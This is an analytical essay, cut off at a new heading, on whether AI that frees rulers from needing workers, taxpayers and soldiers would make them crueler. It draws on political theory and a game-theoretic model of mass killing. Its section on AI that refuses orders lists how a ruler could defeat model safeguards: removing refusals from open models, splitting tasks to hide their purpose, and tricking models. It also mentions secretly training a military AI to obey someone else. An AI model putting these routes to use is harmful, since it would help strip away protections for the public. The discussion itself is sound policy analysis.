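# Would rulers who no longer need their people, because of AI, treat them more cruelly?

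## The claim that rulers are restrained by needing their people

Rulers have always depended on their subjects to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army and the police. Political writers since at least the sixteenth century have argued that this dependence limits how badly rulers can treat their people. If AI enabled machines to do the farming, fighting and spying, a ruler might stay rich and in power without the population's help, and that limit would disappear.

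Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Rulers need their subjects, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Because rulers need them, subjects have leverage: they can stop working, stop paying or refuse to fight.
3. That leverage limits how cruel rulers can afford to be.
4. AI removes the need.
5. So rulers with AI will treat their people more cruelly.

Any one of the argument's four premises can be false while the others are true, and even if all four are true, the conclusion does not quite follow.

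### Where the idea comes from

Around 1552 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, argued in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like everybody else, and relies on his own subjects to spy on and beat one another. He concluded that people don't have to overthrow a tyrant, because he will fall if they stop serving him.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made the argument more carefully in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume argued that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers depend only on "opinion", by which he meant the belief that a government is useful or has a right to its power. He applied this to the most brutal military despotisms as well as to free governments.

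Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1969) that no government, including Hitler's and Stalin's, had ever rested on violence alone. Even a tyrant who rules against everyone "needs helpers in the business of violence", and a regime that governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She allowed that one development, robot soldiers, could change this by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

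Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people will have nothing to withhold once AI drives the trucks and fights the wars. Today, truck drivers can halt an economy, police can stand back and let a protest topple a government, and soldiers can mutiny. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, draws on the literature on "gradual disempowerment" to argue that a state funded by taxes from machines has less reason to respond to its citizens.

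### What the words mean

"Cruelty" is too broad a word for this argument, because it covers harms with quite different causes. A few terms need fixing.

*Independence* is a ruler's ability to stay rich and in power without their subjects' work, taxes or military service. It comes in degrees. A king who pays foreign mercenaries out of his own silver mines is more independent than one who has to ask his towns for money and men.

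A *brake* is anything that makes cruelty or neglect costly, difficult or unwelcome to a ruler. Needing people is only one brake. Another is the conscience of those who carry out orders: Arendt recounts how National Guardsmen with bayonets faced unarmed students at Berkeley, and one of them threw down his arms and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. (A psychiatric examination followed, with a diagnosis of "suppressed aggressions".)

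*Neglect* means letting people suffer or die out of indifference to their welfare, without intending to harm them. A government neglects a flooded province when it sends no food because the food costs more than the province brings in.

*Instrumental repression* is violence used to keep power or to extract something, and it no longer serves a purpose when the threat or the need ends. For example, troops who shoot at strikers to reopen a mine have no reason to keep shooting once it is open.

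*Expressive cruelty* is harm that a ruler does for enjoyment or to display dominance. La Boétie retells the story of a tyrant (Caligula, in the Roman sources) who would caress the throat of the woman he loved and remark that he could have it cut with one order, though he gained nothing from the threat.

*Ideological cruelty* is harm that a doctrine calls for because it holds that the victims deserve the harm or must disappear. The Nazi murder of the Jews is the obvious example. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt’s Theory of Totalitarianism*, Arendt distinguished totalitarian rule from ordinary tyranny because totalitarian rule carried out supposed laws of Nature or History and could not be explained by a tyrant's self-interest.

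Real atrocities mix these kinds of harm. For example, a commander may enjoy a massacre that his government ordered for strategic reasons. The distinctions still matter because a ruler's need for people affects each kind differently.

### How each premise can fail

Rulers may need some people very badly and the rest hardly at all. Hume wrote that the sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", so long as he led his slave-soldiers or his palace guard like men, which is hard to square with the comforting reading of his essay. La Boétie counted five or six people who have the tyrant's ear, six hundred who profit under those six, and six thousand who hold provinces and offices under the six hundred. The ruler depends on these people as individuals, but he needs the peasants outside the pyramid only as a mass and can do without a good many of them.

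Nor does being needed automatically give anyone leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food, as Borretti notes, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered, and could not act together. Soviet citizens were literate and ran an industrial economy, and on Borretti's account the state kept them weak by watching and censoring every channel through which they might have organised. He condenses this into a rough formula, in which a group has power if and only if it has

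(violence **or** work) **and** coordination.

Borretti admits that this is not a complete theory of politics (it has no place for priests, for example). But it shows, as the five-step argument does not, that AI could destroy the coordination long before it replaces the work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A ruler with such tools might still need every farmer and miner in the country, but they would have lost the means to bargain.

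Even when people have leverage over their ruler, it may not make the ruler gentler. Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign, which worked against the British in India, would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler. A general strike gives people bargaining power, but it also threatens the ruler, and some rulers respond to threats by shooting. Leverage can also belong to the soldiers who carry out the ruler's cruelty. La Boétie noticed that a tyrant's guards will put up with ill-treatment from above if they may inflict it on those below, so soldiers can use their bargaining power to get permission to plunder villages.

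Whether AI would really remove rulers' need for their people is a large, separate question. Some who worry that it would focus mainly on force. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that strikes might stop working if machines could replace the strikers. The best objection comes from a commenter on a forum essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, who argues that no practical number of robots can secure a mine in the middle of a truly hostile population. The mine's owner would still need the locals to accept his rule, unless he was willing to kill them or drive them out. On this view, the need for people's acquiescence protects them least from rulers who are willing to commit mass murder.

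The conclusion of the numbered argument depends on two conditions that the argument doesn't address. Removing a restraint on rulers leads to more cruelty only if something is pushing them towards cruelty and the other restraints fail. Irwin and colleagues predict that states will lose the incentive to look after their people, which is a forecast of neglect. Neglect can kill too, but evidence that rulers will neglect their people is not evidence that they will set out to harm them.

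### Need is also a reason to hurt people

A ruler's need for his people can motivate cruelty as well as restrain it. In La Boétie's own list of grievances, the tyrant takes his subjects' revenues, plunders their fields, and leads their children off to be butchered in his wars. Nearly everything on the list is something he wants from them. A ruler with no use for harvests or conscripts would have no reason to seize either, so independence might remove motives for cruelty along with the restraint.

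In *A Framework of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright defines exploitation as one group growing richer by appropriating the labour of another. The exploiters therefore need the exploited to stay alive and keep working. The same need obliges them to supervise, threaten and punish, because people control how much effort they make. Wright distinguishes this from oppression in which the stronger group wants something the weaker group has, such as land, but has no use for its labour. He compares European settlement in southern Africa and North America. White settlers took the land in both places, but in South Africa they relied on Africans as tenant farmers, farmhands and miners. In North America they did not rely on Native labour, and when Native Americans resisted, genocide was an available strategy.

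Rulers who no longer need their subjects might not lose interest in them. A ruler who no longer wants people's work may still want the land they live on, the water they drink or the minerals underneath them. That ruler would have no motive to force people to work, but would still have a motive to remove them, and would no longer lose needed labour by doing so.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models how a need for workers can both encourage and discourage coercion. When workers are scarce, the price of what they produce rises, so a landlord gains more by forcing them to produce it. But scarcity also improves the workers' *outside options*, meaning what they could get by leaving, which reduces coercion. In the model, a fall in available labour increases coercion if and only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises outside options.

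After the Black Death of 1346–53, serfdom intensified in eastern Europe, while forced labour declined in the west. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts the old dispute over the plague's effects. One school attributed the eastern increase to a shortage of workers, but western Europe had lost a comparable share of its people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model is consistent with both outcomes if towns offered western peasants somewhere better to go.

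Machines that flood the market with cheap labour would presumably reverse the same two forces. Rulers would gain less from forcing people to work, but people would also have fewer places to escape to. If human work became worthless to the ruler, this motive for coercion would vanish. The period before that looks worse, because a ruler with cheap surveillance but no capable robots would still have strong reason to extract work from people and little to fear from them.

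Rulers' need for labour could only have restrained expressive and ideological cruelty, since it was never the motive for it. Losing that need would remove any restraint it provided but leave the motives for such cruelty in place.

### Why history can answer only indirectly

We can't test this claim directly by comparing rulers who needed their people with rulers who did not, because every ruler so far has needed them. La Boétie remarked that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them, and he named Domitian and Commodus among the many tyrants killed by their intimates. These emperors faced almost no legal limits, but they still depended on the people around them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could instead store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, an option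 no emperor had.

The evidence therefore has to come from comparing cases where people were needed more with cases where they were needed less, such as states that relied on taxes with states that relied on oil revenue, or settlers who wanted labour with settlers who wanted land. Such comparisons always carry two risks.

The North American and South African cases differ in more than the need for labour. In North America, epidemics devastated the Native population and settlers came to outnumber it heavily, while whites in South Africa remained a minority. This difference in numbers might explain much of the contrast that Wright attributes to labour. Generalising from the plague is risky for the same reason. Scarce workers became serfs in eastern Europe but not in the west, so a historian who knew only the east would have drawn the wrong general rule.

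The other danger is extrapolation. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), King and Zeng warn that when a what-if question lies too far from the available data, the answer depends on the statistical model's assumptions, even if the model is well specified. Standard methods give little sign of this. King and Zeng had already proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) that inferences farther from the data can depend more on the choice of model. Two models that agree about every state that has ever existed can therefore disagree completely about a state with no human soldiers.

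This claim is especially hard to test because the effect of need may not be gradual. Borretti asks why countries did not turn authoritarian as their workers moved from factories into services. He answers that the remaining dockers and truck drivers can still shut everything down, which protects office workers too. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to falsify. It implies that countries might stay free until no one is indispensable, and change only then. If he is right, a century in which governments only partly depended on their people and still treated them well would not show whether need had restrained them.

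## How far AI can free a ruler from workers, taxpayers and soldiers

AI is replacing people at very different speeds in the roles rulers need them for. In late 2026, AI could do much of people's desk work, machines did a smaller part of their manual work, and no army could fight without soldiers. Two works from 2025 explain how rulers might stop needing people altogether.

### How the need could disappear

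Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, in 2025. They assume that states and companies look after ordinary people for only two reasons: people bring in money, and people can remove those in power, by voting or by revolting. In their account, AI undermines both:

1. AI does most jobs more cheaply than people can, so companies stop hiring people.
2. Income goes to the owners of AI, and states come to live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their products.
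3. Schools, roads and welfare no longer pay for themselves by making citizens more productive, so governments cut them.
4. People without wages have little to bargain with and little to spend, so companies lose interest in them as customers too.
5. In autocracies, AI surveillance finds rebels early and drones defeat the ones it misses, so rulers have less reason to buy the public off.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because a country can't run out of it and because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices.

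The argument depends mostly on its starting assumption, which looks too cynical. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners vote, but then AI would have to weaken people's votes as well as their wages before a democracy abandoned them. Drago and Laine admit that institutions change slowly, but they think incentives win in the long run. Some of their evidence is ancient. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power then spread out again. But those changes took centuries, so they are weak evidence of how fast a modern government would close its schools.

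Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is selfish. They argue that governments and markets roughly serve people's interests partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because neither could run without people. They suspect the second reason matters more, though we hardly notice it because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without people. A government that keeps human analysts, officials and soldiers will fall behind rivals that replace them. Every government therefore has a respectable reason to automate, and governments could stop needing their people without any of them intending it.

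Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens. They add that a state with automated police and soldiers can mistreat the communities its recruits used to come from, and no longer has to worry that its troops will refuse to shoot. If AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become too complicated for ordinary people to use in their own defence.

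They also distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people lose their influence but stay comfortable, perhaps more comfortable than today, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to get food, land or basic freedoms. So even in this gloomy account, a state that doesn't need its people could treat them decently.

On this account, politicians who rely on AI to write laws and advise them on policy may end up with as little control as everybody else. Such a ruler would depend on machines they can't check instead of on people.

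### Work

American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (everything the economy earns) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Their share is on course to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. A different measure, covering businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, as Phillips reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It was 52.8% a quarter later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

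AI can't have caused most of the decline in labor's share of US income. In EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before companies had anything like today's models. The share has shrunk because profits have grown faster than wages, which doesn't mean that pay has fallen.

Employers wouldn't pay workers half of the country's income if they could do without them, so on these figures the American economy still depends heavily on its workers. But workers' share of income is a poor measure of their leverage, since Borretti's dockers and truck drivers earn only a small part of it. Even if the share fell to 10%, a strike by a few thousand workers in essential jobs could still bring down a ruler.

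The job figures are similarly mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in that time, so American employers needed more people overall. The researchers think AI may be one cause of the white-collar shortfall, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

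The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world's new ones, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation expects labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand, which suggests that some of these robots do jobs that China lacks workers for. A robot that welds car doors also can't do other physical work, such as unblocking a sewer or harvesting rice. Drago and Laine themselves expect robotics to be the bottleneck.

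### Revenue

Governments tax whatever income there is, so if income shifts from pay to profits, taxes should eventually shift too. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' mix of revenue looks more like that of Norway, where oil brings in about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it brings in about 75%. By that test, rich countries had hardly started in 2022, when taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies.

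One objection is that AI companies need customers, and customers need wages. Drago and Laine reply that companies, states and the very rich can trade land, energy, data centres and robots among themselves, and spend the proceeds on their own projects, such as colonising Mars. That seems possible in principle, but an AI industry that sells subscriptions to office workers is far from that kind of economy.

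A government that got most of its tax revenue from three AI companies would also depend on keeping all of them, and each could demand favours in return that did nothing for the public. Kulveit and colleagues point out that using such taxes to pay everyone an income wouldn't restore the old balance of power, because the state would have economic leverage over citizens who no longer had any over it.

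### Force

Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies need humans to carry out repression, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). He wrote that autocracies with AI would not have such limits.

Amodei's claim here is narrower than the argument that rulers hold back because they need their subjects' work. (He makes that economic argument elsewhere in the essay, where he describes the population's role in the economy as democracy's ultimate backstop.) The limits he describes here were loose, since the worst governments of the twentieth century found the staff they needed. AI would add only the ability to carry out orders that even those staff would have refused or bungled.

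The failings of a regime's human agents may restrain it as much as their conscience does. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) describes the agents of past regimes as corruptible, insincere, jealous and fickle, flaws that kept those regimes in a precarious balance. A guard who takes a bribe to let a prisoner escape restrains the regime even if he has no scruples. Machines that can't be bribed would remove this restraint too.

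So far governments have automated surveillance more than violence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, ranging from number-plate cameras to Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system. People still acted on the systems' output. But the paper found that weak compliance by users had made human oversight ineffective, so keeping a person in the process may provide very little restraint.

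Surveillance also makes mistakes. Amodei, quoted in Euronews (2026), imagines an AI that reads billions of conversations and detects disloyalty before it can grow. Suppose such a system watches 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are plotting, and judges 99% of both plotters and innocent people correctly. It catches 9,900 plotters but also flags about a million innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that such errors build up grievances and swamp the security services with useless leads. That is a real problem for a ruler who still has to fear angry subjects. A ruler who didn't fear them could arrest the whole million, so the errors restrain rulers less as they become more independent.

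In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules.

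The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and plans for it to begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This shows that a large military is putting effort into drones, but the command does not amount to an army without soldiers.

If drones did replace mass armies, ordinary people might lose political bargaining power too. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise, reports that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed willing soldiers and money. Rulers' fear of an armed public seems to matter less, since countries where citizens own many guns aren't noticeably more democratic.

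People may keep the vote even if their rulers no longer need them as soldiers. Much of western Europe ended conscription after the Cold War and kept its elections. Von Knebel distinguishes why democracies arise from why they last, and warns that there are too few cases to generalise with confidence. Rebels may also get autonomous weapons, which would give rulers a new reason to keep the public content.

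### What even a well-equipped ruler would need

A ruler with robots to work the farms and patrol the streets would still need advanced chips to run them. Only a handful of companies can make these chips, so most governments would have to import them. Some would also have to import fuel for their power stations. Amodei wants democracies to refuse to sell China chips and chip-making tools, to avoid equipping what he calls an AI totalitarian state. His policy makes sense only if China can't yet make enough of its own. An embargo would work slowly, though, because chips already in data centres would keep running for years.

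A ruler who no longer needs their subjects but relies on imported chips could easily lose that independence. If the robots stopped working, the ruler would need human farmers and policemen again, perhaps at short notice and after treating them badly.

The ruler would also need engineers. Von Knebel notes that skilled people remain a bottleneck in AI development, and that Chinese firms have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. A forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, rejects the idea of a dictator personally commanding a wholly robotic army, because the ruler would also need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. But it also points out that when a government needs far fewer people to use force, fewer people can stop it by refusing.

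Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler must keep the *winning coalition*. For a ruler with AI, it might consist of a few generals, the heads of the main AI companies and the engineers who can change the models. La Boétie's tyrant needed thousands of officials below his six favourites, but a ruler with AI might need only the favourites. Members of this coalition would have great leverage, and the ruler would have strong reason to keep them happy, since an engineer who trains the army's AI could secretly train it to obey somebody else.

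A ruler's dependence on foreigners and specialists looks hardest to remove. It gives a nurse or a bus driver no power over the ruler, and the foreigners and specialists may use their leverage only for themselves.

### AI that refuses orders

The ruler would also need AI that obeys. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would appeal to a government because they wouldn't build rival power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. They add that this holds only if someone succeeds in controlling the systems. Some lawyers and AI companies want to ensure that nobody gets complete obedience from AI.

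*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law article by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents work for governments. An agent would serve its user loyally, but only within the law, and the law would impose duties on the agent directly. The article argues that this has become practical because current models can read and reason about legal texts, so nobody has to translate statutes into computer code.

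AI companies have written related limits into their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It tells Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", even if Anthropic gives the order. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

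Refusal by AI could restrain a ruler more than refusal by soldiers does. Soldiers usually refuse a few at a time, and the commander replaces them. If a million drones run on one model and that model refuses, the commander cannot replace them from within the same fleet. But anyone who removes the refusal from the model removes it from every drone at once. Amodei warns that companies train their models in similar ways and the safeguards may fail together, so switching to another company's model might not help the public either.

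A determined ruler could get round all this in several ways:

- **Use another model.** A state can train its own AI, or download an open model and train the refusals out of it. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Forethought warns that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts their commands first, whatever the law says.
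- **Change the law.** An AI that faithfully followed German law in 1936 would have enforced the Nuremberg Laws. Refusing unlawful orders protects people from a ruler who breaks the law, and hardly at all from one who writes it.
- **Hide the purpose.** One system can compile a list of addresses while another plans a transport schedule, and neither job looks criminal on its own. Users can also trick models into ignoring their rules, and Amodei concedes that this is true of every model.
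- **Do nothing.** A ruler who lets a province starve doesn't have to order an AI to do anything. The food just doesn't arrive.

The last of these seems to me the most serious limit on the whole idea, because no improvement in training would fix it.

It is also fair to object that an AI model able to refuse a tyrant can refuse an elected government, which gives the company that writes the model's rules a veto over the state. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose tying refusals to public law, which partly answers this objection, but a ruler could then get around the refusals by rewriting the law.

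### Telling partial from full independence

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* ends with questions that make a good start for a checklist: who owns the productive assets, how much the state relies on widespread work and taxes, how hard it is for citizens to organise, and how many people must cooperate before the government can use force. The table below adds a ruler's remaining needs.

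A ruler can be independent in one row and dependent in another. Rulers of oil states, for instance, get money without taxing work much, but they still need human guards. Full independence requires everything in the right-hand column at once, for as long as the ruler means to stay in power. No government was close to that in late 2026.

| What the ruler needs | Partial independence | Full independence |
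|---|---|---|
| Work | Machines do most jobs, but some group of workers could still stop food, power or transport | No strike could stop any of them |
| Revenue | A few companies or one resource supply most of the money | The ruler owns the source of the money and needs nobody's taxes |
| Force | Drones and surveillance reduce the number of soldiers and police | Machines can hold cities, mines and borders without human troops |
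| Upkeep | Human engineers and technicians keep the machines running | Machines repair and replace one another |
| Supplies | Chips, fuel or parts come from abroad, and an embargo would restore the need for people | The ruler can make or store enough of everything |
| Winning coalition | A small circle of insiders could still remove the ruler | No insider could |
| Obedient AI | The AI refuses some orders, or somebody else controls its training | The AI carries out every order and answers only to the ruler |

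## Calculating when a selfish ruler shares, neglects or kills

A ruler who answers to nobody could still choose to be generous. Political scientists and economists have worked out what rulers would do if they cared only about wealth and staying in power. No real ruler is exactly like that, but the exercise shows when a ruler would have reason to kill people even without hating them.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

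Selectorate theory is a general account of how leaders stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) describes every government by the size of its winning coalition and the size of its *selectorate*, the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. An elected president's winning coalition may contain millions of voters, while a junta leader's may contain only twenty officers.

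Every leader has rivals who want the job. According to *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk by the people who developed the theory, a leader survives them by paying the coalition just enough that its members wouldn't do better by defecting.

The size of the coalition affects whether a ruler pays it in cash or public services. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to hand out. If 500 officers share it, each gets $2 million, and no public hospital is worth that much to any of them. If 10 million voters share it, each gets $100, and most would probably prefer a hospital. Other people can use the hospital too, so a large coalition can benefit people who don't belong to it.

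If AI cut the coalition to a handful of people, the theory predicts that the ruler would pay them lavishly and build very few hospitals.

People can do work a ruler needs without belonging to the coalition that keeps him in power. King Leopold II of Belgium needed the Congolese to gather his rubber, but he stayed in control of the Congo through a colonial army and a small group of henchmen. He had to keep them loyal, but he could force everyone else to work.

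The political scientists Arena and Nicoletti dispute the part about hospitals. They show that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Such leaders may prefer "club goods", such as clinics for party members, that benefit one group and exclude others. If Arena and Nicoletti are right, people outside the coalition can't count on receiving much, even when the coalition is large.

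Selectorate theory therefore gives a reason to expect a ruler with a tiny coalition to neglect the people outside it, but it doesn't cover when such a ruler would want them dead.

### When killing pays

Three economists took up that question. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model a country with two groups, one of which is in power. The same sequence repeats every period (call it a year):

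1. Both groups work. Each person produces β, so a population of N produces βN. The country also earns R from natural resources such as oil, which needs no labour.
2. The group in power announces how it will divide the total, βN + R.
3. Each group decides whether to fight. Peace requires both to choose it.
4. A war destroys d. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population.
5. The winner takes what is left, holds power, and decides how many of the losers to kill.

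The number δ measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a unit of income next year is worth 0.9 of a unit today, and a unit every year from next year on is worth δ/(1 − δ), or 9 units.

The threshold for killing comes from comparing two amounts. Call the size of the ruling group Nj and the size of the weaker group Ni. This year's harvest is already in, so killing the weaker group would cost the ruler only its work from next year onwards. That work is worth

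δβNi/(1 − δ).

On the other side is the price of peace. The weaker group will fight unless the ruler gives it at least what it could expect from fighting. Its chance of winning is Ni/N. If it wins, it takes this year's output minus the damage, kills the ruling group, and from then on keeps all the resource income as well as its own output. The price of peace is therefore

(Ni/N) × [βN + R − d + δ(R + βNi)/(1 − δ)].

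Killing pays when the price of peace is higher than the value of the work. Ni cancels from both sides, and solving for R gives the threshold:

R* = (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj.

If resource income is above R*, a purely selfish ruler would be better off without the weaker group.

In a country of 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, with d = 50 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 49 when each person produces 1 unit a year. Resources then have to bring in about half as much as the whole population does before the ruler gains by killing. The threshold falls to 27 if each person produces 0.5 units, to 9.4 if each produces 0.1, and to 5 if their work is worthless.

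Resource income of 5 a year for ever is worth 50 today, which is exactly what one war destroys. Below that level nobody could gain by fighting, so the weaker group can't credibly threaten to fight and the ruler doesn't have to pay it anything.

AI would push a country towards the threshold in two ways. It would lower β, the value of human work. It would also raise R, because in this model R covers any income that doesn't depend on people, whether it comes from an oil well or a robot factory.

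The threshold also depends on the relative size of the groups. If the ruling group had 90 members instead of 60, the threshold at β = 0.5 would be 40.5 instead of 27. A small minority that won a war and killed everybody else would have a tiny workforce, so it would have less to fight for and the ruler could buy it off with less per head. When β is zero, this protection disappears and the threshold is 5 whatever the size of the groups.

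War is also wasteful in this model, which should make both sides want a deal. With β at 0.1 and R at 50, lasting peace is worth 600 units to the two groups together, counting all future years. A war in which the winner exterminates the loser would leave them with about 507 on average. But each group knows that it may lose power one day and that the other may then destroy it, so it has a reason to strike first while it holds power, as Anderton and Brauer (2019) explain in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*. Some of the model's equilibria are peaceful. Under some conditions, though, even the attainable equilibrium with the largest total surplus includes war and mass killing, so the two sides can't always avoid them by coordinating on a better outcome.

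### If revolt became impossible

The following extends the paper's model and is not one of its results. Esteban and colleagues tie the chance of winning to population, so a group with 40% of the population wins 40% of the time. A ruler with a drone army would have much better odds than that, so suppose the weaker group has no chance of winning.

The ruler can then keep the peace without paying the weaker group anything, so the group gets nothing and killing its members would save no money. As long as their work is worth something, the ruler would lose by killing them, so they stay alive and the ruler takes what they produce. Once their work is worth nothing, the ruler neither gains nor loses by killing them, which is called neglect here.

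However, a ruler who neglects people in this model is indifferent between neglecting them and helping or killing them, so even a slight reason to prefer one option would change the outcome. A ruler with slight sympathy would send food, and one who wanted the land under a village would clear the village. *Strategic Mass Killings* identifies another possible reason.

Suppose law, custom or outside pressure obliges the ruler to leave the powerless group a minimum share. Measure it against an equal division, so that a minimum share of 50% means each person gets half of what an equal split would give. Killing then pays if the minimum share is larger than

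δβN/(βN + R).

By killing people, the ruler saves their rations from this year onwards but loses their work from next year onwards. As β falls to zero, so does the formula's value, and a ruler who has to feed people whose work is worthless would save money by having fewer of them. Anderton and Brauer link this logic to the German occupation of Poland and the western Soviet Union, where conquered regions had little industry and the occupiers came to see people they had no work for as "useless eaters".

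The table uses the same country, with resource income fixed at 50. The second column gives the threshold from the original model. The third comes from the extension, with the chance of a successful revolt set freely. The last column is for the case where revolt is impossible.

| Output per person (β) | Resource income above which killing pays (R*) | Chance of a successful revolt above which killing pays | Minimum share above which killing pays |
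|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 39.6% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 26.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 7.3% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 5 | any chance | any share |

I don't think the minimum-share result is an argument against welfare laws, because it depends on an obligation strong enough to make a ruler give people food but too weak to stop the ruler from killing them. A court that could enforce the handouts would usually try to prevent the killing too. This combination is easier to imagine with foreign donors, who might check a government's welfare budget without seeing its prisons.

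Limits on killing can also backfire in the model. According to Anderton and Brauer, a tighter limit can make a ruler more eager to kill, because the ruler may want fewer of the other group to survive. Morelli (2016) concludes in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings* that nobody can judge minimum standards or threats of intervention without looking at a country's economy and social divisions.

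### Why the order matters

A fully independent ruler no longer needs or fears the people. In these calculations, the outcome depends heavily on whether the need or the fear disappears first.

When β is 1, a revolt has a 40% chance of success and resource income is 50, the ruler is almost indifferent between keeping the weaker group and killing it. If machines take over most of the work first, β falls to 0.1. Keeping the peace then costs 198 units, while the group's future work is worth only 36, so the ruler would be 162 units better off without the group.

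Suppose instead that surveillance and drones come first and cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1%, while people still do all the work. Keeping the peace now costs the ruler 9 units, and the people's work is worth 360, so the ruler keeps them alive and takes nearly everything they make. This extraction could be brutal, but it gives the ruler no reason to exterminate them. If β later falls to 0.01, killing them gains the ruler about 1 unit in a country whose total future income is worth 510, so a mild moral objection or the cost of ammunition would outweigh the gain.

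So people are in most danger when their ruler doesn't need them but still has reason to fear them. This means a partly independent ruler can be more dangerous than a fully independent one. The five-step argument doesn't account for this because it is based only on the ruler's loss of need.

A ruler's fear of the people can encourage killing or deter it, and the threshold captures only one of these effects. In the first case, the ruler would keep about 402 units by paying for peace but could expect only 308 from an open war, which carries a 40% chance of losing everything. Only a ruler who can kill without a fair fight would gain the 162 units. That might be possible just after winning a war, or in the years between the ruler getting a drone army and the rebels getting their own. By this logic, people who can't defend themselves today but might be able to in ten years are worse off than people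 who can defend themselves now.

It isn't clear whether AI will first reduce the threat of revolt or the need for labour. Surveillance is more advanced than robotics, so the threat of revolt could shrink first. But AI is replacing office workers faster than soldiers, and soldiers can change sides. Dismissed soldiers and police officers may best fit the dangerous combination of being able to revolt and no longer being needed. They know how to fight and how the regime works, and after automation the ruler would have no job for them.

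### What the data on mass killing show

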